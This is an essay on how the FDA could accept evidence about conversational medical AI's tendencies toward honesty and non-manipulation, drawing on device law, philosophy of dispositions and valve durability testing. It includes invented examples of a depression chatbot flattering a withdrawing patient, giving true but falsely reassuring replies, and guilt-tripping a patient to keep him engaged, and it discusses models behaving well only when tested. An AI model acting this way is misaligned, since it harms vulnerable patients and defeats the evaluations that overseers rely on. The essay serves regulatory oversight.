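# Honesty and Non-Manipulation as Evidence: How Medical Device Regulators Could Accept Claims About an AI Model's Dispositions

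## How medical device regulators decide what may be sold

Medical device regulators are the public bodies that decide which machines, implants, tests and programs a company may sell for medical use, and on what evidence. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For software that uses artificial intelligence, the central evidence is usually a performance claim, which states how often the device gives the right result on a defined task and population, such as finding 92% of the tumors in a set of scans. Companies now want to sell software that holds conversations with patients. Such software may also flatter a patient, mislead without stating anything false, or press the patient to keep talking, and a rate of right answers doesn't measure these tendencies. Whether a regulator could accept evidence about them depends first on what regulators require of any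 device.

### What makes software a medical device

US law defines a device mainly by its purpose. A product counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body by means other than chemical action. Congress has exempted some software, including programs used only for hospital administration and programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to disease.

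A device's intended use is the medical purpose its manufacturer gives it. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for a committee of outside advisers, describes this as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the labeling. The agency can infer that intent from labels, advertisements, spoken statements, the product's design and how the company distributes it. The indications for use are a narrower statement of which patients and conditions the device is for.

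One app can therefore be a medical device while another running the same code is not. Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, collects the FDA's examples. An app advertised for relaxation or stress management is sold on a wellness claim, which the device rules do not cover, but an app advertised to help treat an anxiety disorder is a device. Software that advises clinicians can fall outside the definition of a device if they can review the basis for its advice, but software that gives recommendations to patients cannot. The FDA also chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk devices, such as an app that offers a coping "skill of the day" to people with a psychiatric diagnosis.

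On this logic, general-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside the FDA's authority because their makers do not sell them as treatments. People use them that way anyway. The trade publication MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who use large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) reported using one for mental health.

Intended use also determines what the manufacturer must prove. A company that says its software treats depression must show that it does so in the patients named in the indications. The regulator treats anything else the software does mostly as a risk to weigh against that benefit.

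### Risk classes and routes to market

The FDA assigns each device to one of three classes, based on how much regulatory control it needs. Class I devices carry the lowest risk. They must meet general controls, such as registration, quality rules and injury reporting, but most can be sold without prior FDA review. Class II devices carry moderate risk and usually must also meet special controls, which are requirements specific to one type of device, such as particular tests or labeling. Class III devices carry the highest risk.

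Three routes lead to the market:

- In a 510(k) notification, named after a section of the law, the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate.
- A De Novo request is for a new kind of device of low to moderate risk that has no predicate. If the FDA grants it, the agency creates a new device type, and later products can use the first one as their predicate.
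- Premarket approval is for high-risk devices, and the manufacturer must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently, without leaning on an earlier product.

The legal test depends on the route to market. For premarket approval or a De Novo request, the manufacturer must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. For a 510(k), it must show that the device is substantially equivalent to its predicate, meaning that it is as safe and effective as the predicate.

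Two autism products show how the routes connect. In June 2021 the FDA granted Cognoa's De Novo request for software that helps clinicians diagnose autism in children. That created a new device type, and a year later the agency cleared a competitor, EarliPoint, under the same type. Special controls also apply to a device type. On November 30, 2026 the FDA finalized class II status for software that analyzes images from capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a small camera. According to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026), the special controls address risks including algorithm failure and false positives.

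The 510(k) is the most common route for AI. In July 2025 the FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 AI-enabled devices, of which 1,195 (96%) had 510(k) clearance. Generative AI, which produces new text or images instead of sorting inputs into categories, may not fit that route as easily. In FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), agency staff thought the technology would likely raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, even in a device with the same intended use as an older, non-generative one. If so, the older device could not serve as a predicate, and the manufacturer would need a De Novo request or premarket approval.

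### How many AI devices the FDA has authorized

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries as of its September 4, 2026 update. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) puts the previous year's total at 1,451. The list is probably incomplete because the FDA compiles it by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, as the vendor IntuitionLabs points out. Radiology accounted for 76% of the devices authorized through the end of 2025.

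None of the 1,614 devices uses generative AI. A government spokesperson confirmed to MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had yet to authorize one that does. A month earlier, the FDA had asked in a discussion paper how it should assess such devices.

The FDA has authorized six AI-enabled devices for mental health if autism is counted, and none otherwise. None of them treats a mental health condition by conversation. In its November 2025 briefing, the agency wrote that none of its AI-enabled devices, then just over 1,200, had authorization for mental health uses, and that it had authorized fewer than twenty digital mental health devices without AI. Yet the agency's list contains six AI aids for diagnosing autism, five of which predate the briefing, and the FDA counts autism as a mental illness in that same briefing. Moen found no document that reconciles the briefing's claim with the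 list.

On July 30, 2026, the FDA cleared Motivista, a prescription app for certain symptoms of schizophrenia, but the app does not converse (Moen, 2026, *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*). A pilot program, TEMPO, lets companies collect real-world data without first obtaining authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy, a structured talking treatment, through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Some patients may therefore use a conversational therapy product before any regulator has ruled on one.

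### Sensitivity and specificity

Most of the devices on the list read images or signals, and two figures summarize how well they do it. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the device correctly flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly leaves alone. Suppose a manufacturer tests image-reading software on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease (the numbers are invented):

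| | Disease present | Disease absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software flags the image | 92 | 90 |
| Software does not flag it | 8 | 810 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity is 92 / 100, or 92%, and specificity is 810 / 900, or 90%. With 100 diseased patients, a reviewer can also calculate a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of about 85% to 96%, which indicates how much chance might have affected the result.

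Neither figure depends directly on how common the disease is, but the share of flags that are correct does. In the table, 92 of 182 flags are correct, about half. If only 1% of patients had the disease, the same software would be right in roughly one flag out of twelve. A regulator can therefore evaluate the device once and let each hospital work out what a flag means for its own patients.

All this works because the task is narrow. The input is one kind of image from one kind of patient, so the manufacturer can draw a representative sample of the images the device will receive in use. The software has two possible outputs, and a biopsy or a panel of experts can establish which is right for each patient. A locked model, one that does not change with use, also gives the same output each time it receives the same image, so testing each image once is enough.

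Even here, the accuracy figures depend on which children are counted. Cognoa's software reached 98% sensitivity and 79% specificity in its main study, but only among the 32% of children for whom it gave a result. EarliPoint reached 71% sensitivity and 80.7% specificity against expert diagnosis, but only 56.3% and 68.1% among children whose diagnosis the experts themselves found uncertain. The figures for those children are less reliable because the diagnosis used as the reference may be wrong.

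These figures also don't show that patients fare better. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device cleared through December 5, 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

### What a conversation changes

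A conversational device lacks most of the conditions that made the table possible. Patients can type about any part of their lives, in any wording. The FDA staff conceded in 2024 that testing every conceivable input would be unreasonable, and that slightly rephrasing a request can change the response.

The output can also vary when the input stays the same, because a language model computes a probability for each possible next word and usually draws one at random. Testing each input once therefore no longer establishes how the device will respond to it. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but this doesn't make the model less sensitive to phrasing.

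Longer conversations make both problems worse, because each reply becomes part of the input to the next. If a patient had only ten meaningfully different things to say at each turn, a conversation of twenty turns could take 10^20 paths, before counting any variation in the software's replies. A reply that is harmless at the start of a conversation may be harmful after an hour of talk about hopelessness. The natural unit of testing is therefore the whole conversation, or several weeks of them, and reviewers have no equivalent of a biopsy result to establish what the right conversation would have been.

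Generative AI can even make it harder to keep a product within its intended use. The FDA staff gave the example of an app that tells people whether published studies have found an interaction between an herb and a drug. The agency treats the ordinary version as low-risk. A generative version might go on to recommend a different combination, giving treatment advice the manufacturer never intended. The manufacturer may have little insight into why, because many such products run on a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that another company often supplies.

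The committee of outside advisers that met in November 2024 wanted to keep sensitivity and specificity where they apply and to add other measures, such as stress tests, checks of whether results repeat, and an estimate of the hallucination rate, which is how often a model presents false content as true. These additions are sensible, but a hallucination rate counts only false statements.

### A device that treats depression

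When the same committee met again on November 6, 2025, the FDA gave it a hypothetical device to discuss. The device runs on a large language model and imitates a conversation with a human therapist. It is indicated for treating major depressive disorder in adults aged 22 and older who are not currently in therapy. In the scenario, a healthcare provider has diagnosed a patient with the disorder. The patient has spells of tearfulness as stress builds up and has repeatedly refused therapy, but is willing to try software. The provider prescribes the device for the patient to use alone at home.

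The product would be a new type of device. The nearest existing type, computerized behavioral therapy, covers software that supplements usual care under a prescriber's supervision, while this product would provide the therapy itself.

The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that the advisers saw probable benefits in the scenario, above all earlier and wider access to therapy, especially in rural areas. The risks they listed included hallucinations, bias, and missed cues that a human therapist would have noticed. When the FDA extended the scenario to over-the-counter sale and to software that makes the diagnosis itself, the advisers also raised the risks of self-harm and unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

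Three invented conversations with this device show what a check for false statements would miss.

A patient writes that he has decided to quit his job and stop answering his sister's calls. The software replies that many people feel relief after leaving a stressful job, that adults may set limits with their relatives, and that his plan is brave. Both factual claims are true, but calling the plan brave is flattery. Withdrawal from other people is common in depression, and a competent therapist would probably have asked what had happened that week before praising the plan.

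Another patient has slept three hours a night for two weeks and feels hopeless more often than before. She asks whether she should call the doctor who prescribed the software. She reads in reply that symptoms of depression often rise and fall, that setbacks are common during treatment, and that many patients improve, all of which is correct. She wrongly concludes that she doesn't need to call, and nothing in the reply would have led her to do so. The advisory committee had thought it important for patients to have a plan with their provider for this situation.

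In the last conversation, a patient who has barely left home in a month says good night early because a friend has invited him out. The software replies that he has talked with it on each of the past twenty evenings, that tonight's exercise is half finished, and that people who drop out of treatment early tend to do worse. It asks whether he is sure he wants to give up that work. He feels guilty and cancels on his friend. The advisers suggested tracking patients' engagement with the device after it goes on sale, and on that measure alone the evening would look like a success.

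A reviewer who checked these replies sentence by sentence would find no hallucinations. The faults are in what the software left out, what it praised, and when it brought up a true fact. The regulator also couldn't conclude much about the product from the three transcripts, since even a good human therapist sometimes has bad sessions. It would need to know how often the device behaves like this, with which patients, and whether it would do so in untested conversations.

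## What a claim about a disposition says

A disposition claim states that a device tends to behave, or not to behave, in a certain way across a stated range of conditions, including untested ones. A statement about how the depression device would behave in conversations nobody has tested is one example. Philosophers have argued since the 1920s about what such claims mean, mostly using glass and electrical wire as examples. Their puzzle cases are useful here because software can produce cases similar to most of them.

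### Fragile glasses and live wires

A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The obvious explanation is that it would break if someone struck it. The simple conditional analysis generalizes this explanation: an object is disposed to do M in situation S if and only if it would do M if S happened. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine endorsed this analysis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006).

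C. B. Martin published the best-known objection in 1994. A "live" wire, in his example, is one disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a machine, the electro-fink, that senses when a conductor is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live just in time. The simple analysis counts the wire as live because it would conduct if touched, but it is dead. The machine can also run in reverse, shutting off a live wire at the moment of contact, so that the wire is live until touched but would never conduct. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis 1997) points out that this reverse machine can be an ordinary fast circuit breaker. A fink is anything that adds or removes a disposition in response to the event that should trigger it.

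A mask blocks a disposition's effect without removing the disposition. A glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if knocked. Poison is still poisonous when the person who swallows it has an antidote.

Philosophers have tried to repair the analysis in several ways, two of which matter here. Lewis held that a glass is fragile if it has some internal property, which he called a causal basis, that would join with a blow to cause breaking, provided the glass kept that property for long enough. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman held that an object is disposed to do M in a situation if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the specific scenarios that fit the situation. On their account, the wrapped glass is fragile because it would break in enough of the other scenarios. Critics object that there are infinitely many scenarios and no obvious way to weight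 them. According to *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (Gebharter, 2021), no analysis built on conditionals had yet dealt satisfactorily with every counterexample.

A regulator can count cases and decide the weights itself, by stating which patients and situations matter and how much, because it doesn't need a definition that holds up in every thought experiment. Lewis's causal basis is useful for extending a claim to untested situations. If engineers understand what inside a device produces a behavior, they have a reason to expect the same behavior in those situations.

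### A template for the claim

"Honest" and "non-manipulative" resemble "fragile" and "live" in that they don't state their own conditions. Philosophers deal with this by rewriting the everyday word. Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, starts from "the wire is live" and arrives at a statement that names the wire, the time, the trigger and the response. A regulator could ask manufacturers to do the same, in this form:

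> In conditions C, under pressures P, behavior B occurs at a rate no higher than r, for version V.

For flattery by the depression device, a completed claim might look like this (the values are invented):

| Part | What the manufacturer states | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C | Who uses the device and how | Adults with major depressive disorder, in English, in conversations of up to 40 turns over 12 weeks |
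| P | What might push the device toward the behavior | The patient asks for approval up to three times, or reacts to doubt with distress |
| B | Conduct that a grader can recognize | The device praises a plan to withdraw from work, family or treatment without asking about the reasons |
| r | A limit and its unit | 1 in 200 conversations |
| V | Everything that shapes the output | The model, its settings, the system prompt and any filters |

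The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the developer gives the model before the patient's first message.

Pressures need their own line because an average can hide them. Suppose the device flatters in 0.1% of ordinary conversations and in 10% of those in which the patient pleads for approval, and that 1% of conversations involve pleading. The overall rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 0.2%, comfortably below the limit of 0.5%. A patient who pleads still faces a rate twenty times the limit. The claim should therefore mean that the rate stays at or below r under each listed pressure p:

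Pr(B | C, p, V) ≤ r, for every p in P.

A performance claim, such as a sensitivity of 92%, covers only the conditions of the test population that the manufacturer sampled. A disposition claim also covers situations outside the sample, such as the twelfth week of use when the study lasted eight weeks, or a kind of pleading that no tester thought of. A confidence interval doesn't account for the possibility that the model behaves differently in those situations.

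The line between the two kinds of claim isn't sharp. If a manufacturer could randomly sample conversations from real use, the rate of flattery in them would be an ordinary performance figure. But a new device has had little or no real use, and patients may change how they talk to it once they know it well.

### Capabilities, features and intentions

A capability is something a device can do under at least some conditions, and a single transcript can prove it. A tendency concerns how often the device does it. Philosophers often don't distinguish the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "ability", "capability" and "tendency" as near-synonyms for a disposition, and Barbara Vetter analyzes dispositions in terms of what an object *can* do. The difference matters for medical devices because software that helps a patient recognize a manipulative partner must be able to describe manipulation,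 and so could probably also write manipulative messages. Requiring proof that a device cannot manipulate would rule out useful products. Regulators need evidence instead that the device rarely manipulates patients.

Design features are easier to check than dispositions. A reviewer can inspect the device and confirm that it has a filter against flattery or a button that calls the prescriber. A device with such a filter may still flatter patients, though, so the filter supports a claim about the device's disposition but doesn't establish it.

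A model's dispositions are also different from its developer's intentions. Under US law, what a device is for depends on the manufacturer's intent, but intending to build honest software doesn't make the software honest. Likewise, a system prompt that tells the model never to mislead patients shows what the developer wanted, but not whether the model will comply.

### Whether the model has beliefs or motives

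When people call someone honest, they usually mean something about that person's mind, since a liar says what they believe to be false. This raises the question of whether a regulator must determine whether a language model believes anything before accepting a claim that the model is honest.

The template avoids this question, since none of its five parts refers to a belief or a motive. If the software praises a patient's plan to stop answering his sister's calls, and he stops, he is just as isolated whether or not the software was trying to please him.

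The question would also be hard to settle. On dispositionalist theories, to believe something is to be disposed to act, and perhaps to think or feel, in suitable ways. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes a narrow version, which counts dispositions to behave and to enter other mental states, from a wide version that also requires dispositions to have conscious experiences. Representationalist theories require more of the believer's internal structure. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that language agents, programs built around a language model, can have beliefs and desires on almost all the theories it considers. People who disagree about that conclusion could still read the same transcripts and count the same number of flattering replies.

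One objection is that "honest" now means only "emits few false statements". A device that answered every question with "please ask your doctor" would meet that definition. So would the software in the second of the three invented conversations, which told a patient whose condition was worsening several true things and left her wrongly reassured.

The manufacturer can answer this criticism by defining B as any conduct that graders can identify, not just false statements. B could be leaving out a warning that a competent clinician would have given, or changing a correct answer after the patient objects without offering new information. Claims can also cover patterns across conversations. Two versions of the device might each give 20 wrong answers in 1,000 conversations about whether to call the doctor. One wrongly advises calling ten times and wrongly advises against it ten times. The other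 wrongly advises against calling all 20 times, nearly always after the patient has said she hopes it isn't necessary. A count of false statements would not distinguish the two versions, but a claim about errors that follow the patient's wishes would, without relying on any theory of the software's motives.

If a model had a motive, knowing it would help predict the model's behavior in new situations, so evidence about the model's inner workings could support a claim about its disposition. It would count as evidence of the disposition's causal basis, and the regulator wouldn't have to require it separately. The word "honest" on a label might lead patients to assume the model has a conscience, so a label that described the tested behavior would be safer.

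### Filters, prompts and tests

Suppose the underlying model often flatters patients, and a second program removes the flattery before anyone sees it. Philosophers would call this filter a mask, and they disagree about which dispositions a masked object has. Many hold that a glass wrapped in packing is still disposed to break when struck. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reply that it has only the disposition to break when struck without the packing.

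A regulator can avoid the dispute by stating what V includes. "This device rarely flatters" may be true of the model and filter together even if "this model rarely flatters" is false. The regulator should still want to know about the model, because in that case the product's safety depends on the filter alone. If the model flatters in 10% of conversations and the filter misses 5% of those, patients see flattery in 0.5% of conversations. If pleading raises the model's rate to 40%, patients see flattery in 2%, even if the filter still misses only 5%. The filter may also miss more, since the flattery might become subtler.

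A device may behave well only because of its system prompt. Lewis held that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. Two devices with the same model but different prompts aren't duplicates, so their dispositions can differ. Good behavior that depends on the prompt is therefore a real disposition of the device, though the foundation model doesn't have it on its own. A device maker can't reuse a supplier's claim about the model as a claim about the device, nor can the supplier credit the model with behavior that depends on the device maker's prompt. The prompt may also have less effect after a long conversation, or when a patient tells the software to ignore its instructions, so the manufacturer should test both situations.

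Good behavior that appears only under test is the most serious case. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, partly resembles what Lewis called a finkish disposition, one that "would straight away vanish if put to the test". In Martin's example, the trigger itself removes the disposition, so the wire never conducts for anyone. A test-aware model still flatters real patients who send the same message used in the test, and its internal parameters don't change. Signs of testing act more like packing material that is present only in the laboratory. Under the template, the claim is false however well the device scored, because C describes conditions of use and the device flatters in those conditions.

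### How long a heart valve will last

Regulators already accept claims about behavior in conditions that no one has observed. An artificial heart valve opens and closes about 40 million times a year, and a surgeon who implants one relies on how it will behave years later. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Cardiovascular Implants* (2022) reproduces the international standard for these valves, ISO 5840-1, without changes. The minimum number of test cycles under the standard depends on how the valve would fail:

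- 400 million cycles, about ten years of use, if a failure could cause immediate and total loss of function.
- 200 million cycles, about five years, if the manufacturer has shown that the valve would deteriorate gradually.

Testing valves at the rate of a heartbeat would take ten years, so laboratories run them faster. At 16 cycles a second, 400 million cycles take just under ten months. The test fluid stays near body temperature, and the closed valve must be under normal pressure for at least 5% of each cycle. Technicians inspect the valves and measure their function at least every 50 million cycles. The manufacturer defines failure before the test begins, which makes the definition an acceptance criterion.

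Speed could distort the result, since the materials may respond differently to rapid loading. Manufacturers can check by running some valves at no more than 200 beats a minute for 50 million cycles, which takes about six months, and comparing their wear with that of the faster valves at the same count. If the leaflets (the flaps that open and close) use a material with no clinical history, the manufacturer must do this slower test or justify leaving it out. All valves must also undergo an overload test, which shows how they break. The laboratory raises the pressure in steps to at least 1.5 times the level of very severe high blood pressure, unless the valve fails first.

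Engineers also calculate whether the metal frame will withstand repeated loading, which makes metal crack. They can measure how many cycles a given alloy survives at each level of strain, the degree to which the load deforms it. A computer model estimates the strain at every point of the frame as the heart beats, and the manufacturer has to check the model against independent measurements. The engineers then compare the lowest plausible fatigue strength with the highest plausible strain. In an invented example, if the alloy survives the required number of cycles at 0.6% strain and the worst point in the frame reaches 0.4%, the safety factor is 1.5. This comparison justifies a conclusion about frame sizes and patients' anatomies that nobody has tested on the machine. However, the standard does not allow a manufacturer that relies on published fatigue data to extrapolate them past the number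 of cycles tested.

Results from a Medtronic valve show how much of the confidence comes from the engineering. *Durability Analysis of a Self-Expanding Transcatheter Aortic Valve* (Attizzani, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026) reports a Medtronic-funded test of 12 valves. All 12 still met the standard's performance requirements after 800 million cycles, equivalent to 20 years, and seven did after 1.2 billion. The other five leaked too much because of torn leaflets, and four of the tears were at the edge of the stitching, which suggests a common mechanism. Twelve passes out of 12 are weak statistical evidence, because they are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate as high as 22%. The test also can't reproduce calcium deposits or blood clots, and how well these valves last in patients beyond ten years is still unknown.

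The required cycle count isn't absolute either. On March 17, 2026, the FDA approved the Trilogy valve for patients at high risk from surgery. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2026), the valve met its specifications through 150 million accelerated cycles, short of the required 200 million. The overload test had indicated that the valve would fail gradually, and the frame had survived 600 million cycles without a fracture. The manufacturer had also run a clinical study. The valve also qualified for an "MR Conditional" label, which means it is safe in an MRI scanner under stated conditions. This label is also a claim about a disposition, and its limits are clear to patients and radiologists.

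### What a language model lacks by comparison

In some respects a language model is easier to test than a valve. Every copy of a version is identical, while valves vary with the tissue and the stitching. The model doesn't wear out, and a company can run a million simulated conversations without waiting for a test machine to cycle.

A claim about a model's disposition has nothing like the theory of metal fatigue to support it. Engineers can rank tests of a valve by pressure, because a frame that survives a heavy load should also survive a lighter one of the same kind. Tests of a chatbot can't be ranked this way by how hard a patient pushes. The chatbot may answer carefully when a patient begs it to approve a plan, but praise the plan when a patient mentions it in passing. Passing the harsher test therefore gives little assurance that the chatbot would pass the milder one.

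Engineers also know roughly how valves fail. The standard lists holes, tears, fractures and fraying, and an inspector can look for each. No comparable list exists for failures in conversation, and a model may mislead a patient in a way unlike any the testers have seen. Developers can read every number in a model, so in a sense they can see its whole causal basis, but they have no accepted method for calculating from those numbers how often the model will flatter a depressed patient in week nine.

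A manufacturer without such a theory has to limit its claim more closely to the conditions it tested. If it has tested 40-turn conversations in English, it has weak grounds for a claim about 200-turn conversations or Spanish ones, and the regulator would be right to ask for new tests before either claim went on the label.

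## Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness

A carefully limited claim about flattery helps a manufacturer only if it has a role under US law. Congress set the reasonable assurance standard in section 513 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the FDA explained it in a 1978 regulation, 21 CFR 860.7. Neither mentions sensitivity, specificity or any other measure of accuracy.

### What the standard requires

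The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Classification Procedures* defines safety and effectiveness separately. Reasonable assurance of safety requires valid scientific evidence that the device's probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks, assuming users receive adequate directions and warnings. The evidence must also show that the device poses no "unreasonable risk of illness or injury". For effectiveness, the evidence must show that the device will produce "clinically significant results" in "a significant portion of the target population", though the regulation sets no numerical threshold for either phrase.

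Whether accuracy is evidence of effectiveness depends on the device's intended use. Software that looks for tumors helps patients only if it finds them, so its manufacturer reports sensitivity, while the maker of the depression device would report changes in symptoms. The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, which contains section 513, ties effectiveness to the effect the device "purports or is represented to have" under the conditions in its labeling.

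The regulation also requires the FDA to consider who will use the device, under what conditions, and how reliable it is. It doesn't define reliability, but the word plainly covers how a device behaves from one use to the next, so reliability is the closest concept in the regulation to a disposition.

Valid scientific evidence can come from controlled trials, studies with partial controls or none, case histories documented by qualified experts, and substantial experience with a device already on sale. Isolated case reports and unsubstantiated opinions don't count as proof, though the FDA may use them to identify a device whose safety or effectiveness is questionable. Three transcripts in which the depression device flatters or misleads a patient could therefore raise a doubt that three good transcripts could not remove.

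Safety and effectiveness also require different kinds of evidence. Evidence of safety may include nonclinical investigations, which would cover tests on prepared conversations. Evidence of effectiveness must come mainly from well-controlled investigations, unless the FDA decides that other valid evidence is enough. A manufacturer with good test results but no trial can therefore more easily argue that its device rarely harms patients than that it helps them.

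The rules for controlled studies require the test device to be "standardized in its composition or design and performance", which could cause trouble for software built on someone else's foundation model. If the supplier changed the model halfway through a study, the manufacturer would have tested two devices.

### The comparison in a 510(k)

Most AI devices don't have to meet this standard directly. Under the U.S. Code, a device is substantially equivalent to its predicate if it has the same intended use and the same technological characteristics. If its technology is different, the manufacturer must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate and doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA may request only the minimum information it needs to make this comparison.

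Suppose the predicate is a calculator with a keypad. It can't flatter patients, so there is no measurement of flattery to compare a new device against. A manufacturer that adds conversation could be raising a different question of safety, which would rule out the 510(k) route. But if the FDA regards the conversation as another way of entering numbers, the comparison can go ahead with little or no evidence about how the software talks. The agency appears to have taken this view of a product called UpDoc.

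### What the FDA reviewed in UpDoc

UpDoc is prescription software that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take, following a plan their healthcare provider has set. In its clearance letter of December 23, 2025, the FDA (2025) found UpDoc substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an insulin-dose calculator made by Hygieia. The review took 85 days. Both products belong to a class II device type called "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", which also covers drug-dose calculators.

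Patients can talk or type to a component called the UpDoc Agent. They report their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and the insulin they have taken, and receive new instructions. The agent and a separate component, the Clinical Service, both run in the cloud. The provider chooses the insulin type, the starting and maximum doses, the target range and the rule for adjusting the dose. According to the company's summary, instructions follow "solely" from this protocol. A single adjustment can't exceed 20% unless the provider specifies otherwise. If a patient reports a symptom that the protocol doesn't cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

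The company tested the software, its cybersecurity, and whether patients and providers could use it safely, but did no clinical testing. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists both clinical studies and non-clinical performance as "Not applicable". The reviewers relied on the usability studies and the software documentation. They also authorized a plan for later changes, provided the dosing logic stays deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose.

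The case for safety and effectiveness therefore rested almost entirely on fixed rules. The software tests may have covered the agent's conversation, but neither public document reports how often it misheard a number or reassured someone it should have warned. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that prepares device submissions, identifies the main risk as the model failing to extract the right facts and pass them on. If a patient mentions yesterday's reading and today's in one sentence and the agent records the wrong one, the calculator will apply its rules to the wrong number.

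The rules also depend on what patients choose to report. Suppose a patient asks such an agent whether a dizzy spell is worth mentioning, and it replies that many people feel dizzy now and then. He doesn't log the symptom, so the software never locks. A limit on dose changes reduces the harm from a misheard number, but it does nothing about this kind of false reassurance.

### Whether a generative device is already on sale

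On June 25, 2026, UpDoc (2026) advertised the "First FDA-Cleared Clinical AI Platform" for real-time patient care. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company describes the product as the first medical device software to use patient-facing large language models. UpDoc's announcement seems to contradict the official count of authorized generative devices, which is zero. That count comes from a MedTech Dive article published three months after the announcement, which also quotes UpDoc's chief executive but doesn't address the discrepancy.

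Both statements can be true. The FDA's clearance letter and decision summary describe a dose calculator that patients can talk to, and never mention AI or a language model. Innolitics cites 2024 reporting that UpDoc's technology used several language models, including GPT-4, so the company probably runs the conversation on such models while the FDA classifies the product by its calculator. On this reading, the FDA has not authorized any device as a generative AI device, but some patients are probably already talking to a language model inside a cleared device.

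The FDA hasn't publicly confirmed this explanation. When UpDoc announced its clearance, Innolitics couldn't tell whether the company meant the December clearance or a newer one not yet in the FDA's database. By August the consultancy was citing the December clearance as proof that a narrow language-model function can be cleared through a 510(k). That describes UpDoc fairly, but the clearance is a precedent for confining a model, and the FDA didn't have to accept any claim about how the model tends to behave.

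The makers of the depression device can't take the same approach, because the conversation is the treatment and there is no calculator behind it. They would have to include evidence about the model's behavior in the submission. They could present good behavior as a control on a hazard, as part of the case for effectiveness, as a special control, or as a claim on the label.

### As a control on a hazard

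Device manufacturers manage risk under ISO 14971, an international standard that the FDA recognizes. They list the ways a device could hurt someone, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and reduce the risks that are too high. Under the standard, a safer design takes priority over a protective measure, and a protective measure over a warning. Manufacturers then have to verify that each control is in place and works.

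The FDA's November 2025 briefing named some hazards of generative mental health devices: the device might fail to pass on important medical information, and the patient's symptoms might worsen during use. To address flattery, the manufacturer could train the model to question risky plans (a design control), add a filter (a protective measure), and warn patients that the software may agree with them too readily. A disposition claim would be the evidence that the training and the filter work.

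The manufacturer must also connect the behavior to harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 patients each have 36 conversations with the device over 12 weeks, and that in 1 in 200 conversations it praises a plan to withdraw without asking why. If one in 30 of those 180 conversations leads a patient to abandon treatment, six patients come to harm. The FDA could weigh those six against the patients who recover because of the device. It could not do this if the manufacturer reported only the rate of 1 in 200. How often the flattery leads to harm is probably harder to estimate than how often it occurs.

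If the claim proves false, the comparison of benefit and risk that supported the device may no longer hold. The manufacturer has to investigate and correct the problem under the FDA's quality rules, and may have to recall the product. It may not have misled anyone, since the claim may appear only in its confidential risk file. Treating the claim as evidence of safety and effectiveness is probably the easiest way for regulators to accept it, because nonclinical evidence is acceptable and the law needs no change. But ISO 14971 sets no acceptable level of risk, so two manufacturers could choose different limits for the same behavior, and patients would see neither limit.

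### As part of the case for effectiveness

Honesty might also be part of how a treatment works. In cognitive behavioral therapy, the therapist helps a patient test gloomy or distorted beliefs against the facts. Software that agreed with everything the patient said could hardly do that.

To show effectiveness, the manufacturer needs evidence that patients improve, normally from a well-controlled investigation, because a low rate of flattery isn't a clinically significant result. The disposition claim could then help explain the improvement and support the expectation that it will continue in conversations unlike those in the study. The behavior is more closely linked to the benefit in some products. For example, software meant to tell patients when to seek care is effective largely because it tells them even when they would prefer not to hear it.

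If a claim about the device's disposition proved false, for example because it flattered patients more than its manufacturer believed, a trial's finding that patients recovered would still hold. But the explanation for their recovery would fail, along with any conclusion that depended on it, such as an argument that a new version will work equally well because it is equally candid.

### As a special control

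Special controls apply to every device of a type, so this route would bind competitors too. The Code of Federal Regulations lists performance testing, patient registries and postmarket surveillance among the possible controls. The list does not exclude behavioral tests, and the FDA can add other appropriate actions.

The closest precedent is 21 CFR 882.5801, the regulation for computerized behavioral therapy devices. The FDA created this device type in 2017 for reSET, an app for substance use disorder. The manufacturer must provide clinical data that describe a validated model of behavioral therapy and validate that model as implemented in the device. The software documentation must include a hazard analysis and demonstrate that the device implements the therapy effectively. Labels must warn that the device is not a standalone therapy or a substitute for the patient's medication.

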